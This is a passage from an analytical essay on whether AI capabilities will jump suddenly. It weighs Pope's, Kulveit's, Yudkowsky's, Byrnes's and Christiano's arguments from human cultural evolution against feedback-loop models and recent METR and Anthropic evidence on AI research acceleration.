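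They do often start again when they train a new model, but Pope argues that this wastes little. If each model uses r times as much compute as the one before, all the earlier models together used about

1 / (r − 1)

of the newest model's compute. This is 11% if r is 10, and 50% if r is 3. Even if developers could reuse all of it, the gain would be tiny compared with the one from culture.

Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI could speed up AI research or seek out new training data, for example by running and analysing its own biology experiments. He expects either process to cause a smaller jump than culture did and to leave more time for testing.

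Pope's strongest conclusion is that if we understand the cause of the human leap and AI development lacks it, we should not use evolution to forecast AI at all. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out most arguments from precedent. Knowing how one leap happened doesn't prove that all other leaps need the same cause. But if Pope is right about the cause, the human case is a much weaker reason to expect a leap in AI.

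The AI researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that anyone understands the cause of the human leap well enough to predict from it whether AI will jump suddenly. Animals already had ways to pass on information outside their genes, including imitation and parental teaching. In two areas of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another do the same. Kulveit takes this to suggest that our ancestors could have passed on a great deal of learning if it had been useful enough. If so, the leap must have begun with something other than a new ability to pass on learning, such as the first ideas that spread well enough from brain to brain to evolve on their own.

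He illustrates this with an imaginary spell. Suppose ancestral humans could already memorise long strings of information, and one particular 128-bit string would make them 50% more successful at surviving and reproducing. They would gain nothing until somebody stumbled on it, and would then gain a lot at once. Such a leap depends on finding the right content, and a better channel would not produce it.

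The neurons are weak evidence for a high-capacity channel, since macaques scored zero on the social learning tasks in Herrmann's test battery. Human speech can also convey much more than imitation can, including the reasons for doing something. But Kulveit's general caution is sound, because the evidence on language, copying and population size does not identify a single cause of the human transition. It therefore can't establish whether AI has already passed the relevant point or has a similar leap ahead.

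Kulveit also pointed out that when a user explained a new idea to GPT-4, the model did not retain it in later conversations. That resembles the loss of learning between animal generations that Pope described. An AI that could keep and combine what it learned in millions of conversations might therefore gain something like the advantage that culture gave humans.

### Are there more thresholds ahead?

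Yudkowsky answers the one-time objection in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* by arguing that humans may be only barely past the threshold. On an evolutionary timescale, civilisation appeared so soon after brains could support it that selection had no time to improve them much further. The first species able to build a civilisation is therefore likely to have close to the minimum ability needed. This is a reason not to treat the human level as a natural maximum, though it gives little indication of how much better a mind can get.

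He also thought that AIs could gain much more by copying skills and sharing thoughts directly. If a skill takes a year to learn, a thousand people need a thousand person-years to learn it, but an AI could learn it once and then run as a thousand copies. This would weaken one of the limits on cultural growth, the time each new generation spends learning what the last one knew.

Copying an AI does not automatically bring a leap. Yudkowsky himself ranked more minds below larger or faster ones, and better-designed minds above all of these. He thought no number of chimpanzees could match a human's intellectual output. If he is right, a thousand copies of an AI would add most when they could work on different problems and pool what they learned.

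| Possible threshold | How humans crossed it | Position of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Language and inherited knowledge | Evolution, then learning over many generations | Learned from human writing during training |
| Exact copying of skills | They cannot | Developers can already copy a trained model |
| Keeping what is learned from experience | Ordinary memory | A weakness that Yudkowsky and Soares noted in 2025 |
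| Combining what separate minds learn | Slowly, through speech and writing | Direct merging would be a further step |
| Research that improves the minds doing it | Hardly at all | Partly, and increasingly |

If Anyone Builds It makes a similar concession to Vinding and Pope about the first row. AIs began with some knowledge of language and science, so language and science may not be thresholds for them as they were for humans. But Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's abilities could still jump once its last important weakness, such as poor long-term memory, disappears.

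Byrnes likewise expects large gains from copying AIs, merging what they learn and running them faster. Christiano's view suggests that developers can use many of these advantages before AI reaches the human level, to make up for what it does badly, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Byrnes answers that something must hold AI back long enough for this to happen, and he cannot see what would hold back a system that already had the core of intelligence. His objection is fair for the hypothetical design he has in mind, but LLMs have been very useful while still having serious weaknesses that take years to fix.

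A feedback loop is the clearest way smooth improvement could cross a threshold. Suppose each unit of AI progress helps researchers make k more units. If k is below 1, one unit eventually leads to 1 / (1 − k) units in total, which is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If k is above 1, progress grows without limit in this simple model. The threshold is sharp, as in Fermi's reactor, but the effects become large before k reaches it. How much warning people get depends on how fast k rises. A rise from 0.9 to 1 over ten years would be hard to miss, but the same rise over ten days would look like a jump.

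### What the AI record can show

AI progress looks smooth by some broad measures. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AIs can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that this length has grown roughly exponentially for several years. The trend is evidence against a large threshold in the range of abilities that AI has already passed. But Fermi's reactor also behaved smoothly until the last pull of the control rod, so the trend has little bearing on whether there is a threshold above that range.

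Progress on particular tasks has often been less smooth. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo, which played the board game Go better than people expected, and AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins much better than specialists expected. These cases show that developers can surprise experts by combining mostly familiar techniques. But each jump was in one field, whereas the argument from human evolution is about an ability that works across many. Christiano's view also allows for jumps in fields where few people had been trying hard.

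Some jumps come from the way people measure success. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 82% of the time. A modest improvement can therefore make an unreliable system useful without any new kind of thinking. The change is real for the user and can be sudden, even if the underlying ability improves smoothly.

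The most relevant recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. AI speeding up AI research is one of the feedback loops that Pope thought could cause a fast takeoff, and METR's assessment is evidence that this loop has become strong enough to matter.

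The estimate also counts against Byrnes's prediction that LLMs would remain research tools comparable to a search engine or a programming library. It fits Christiano's expectation that AI will be fairly good at improving AI before it is extremely good at it. But it also fits Yudkowsky's view, because a system approaching the point where k exceeds 1 would speed up before reaching it. A doubled rate of progress doesn't show how far away that point is, or whether rising difficulty will stop AI from reaching it.

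It is also a small change compared with the largest transitions in human history. The economist Robin Hanson, whose 2008 forecast Yudkowsky discusses, grouped the arrival of humans with farming and industry as changes that made growth much faster. He predicted that after the next such change, the world economy would double in a week to a month instead of roughly 15 years, which is about 180 to 780 times as fast. METR measured the progress of AI models, not economic output, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but a doubling is much smaller than the speedup Hanson predicted. Yudkowsky objected that everyone who forecasts from past transitions seems to choose a different set of them.

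Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in AI capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, less than outside estimates had typically been. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the design of a mind matters more than its size. It also weakens Pope's argument that little is lost when developers train a new model from scratch, because that argument depends on each model using much more compute than the last. Even so, if ten successive models used equal amounts of compute, carrying all of it over to the last model would give that model only ten times as much.

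Better algorithms alone are not evidence of a threshold. Gains from hundreds of small improvements would fit Christiano's account, while a single idea that brought most of the gain across many fields would look more like the core that Byrnes describes. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes argues that the usual picture of a long series of algorithmic improvements is somewhat misleading. To the extent that the picture is true, he thinks it reflects LLMs' dependence on data and compute, which a more brain-like AI would not share. His forecast is therefore hard to test against the record of LLMs. It would gain much more support if a new kind of system learned many unrelated skills with little human text and little compute, and soon overtook LLMs that had been improving for years.
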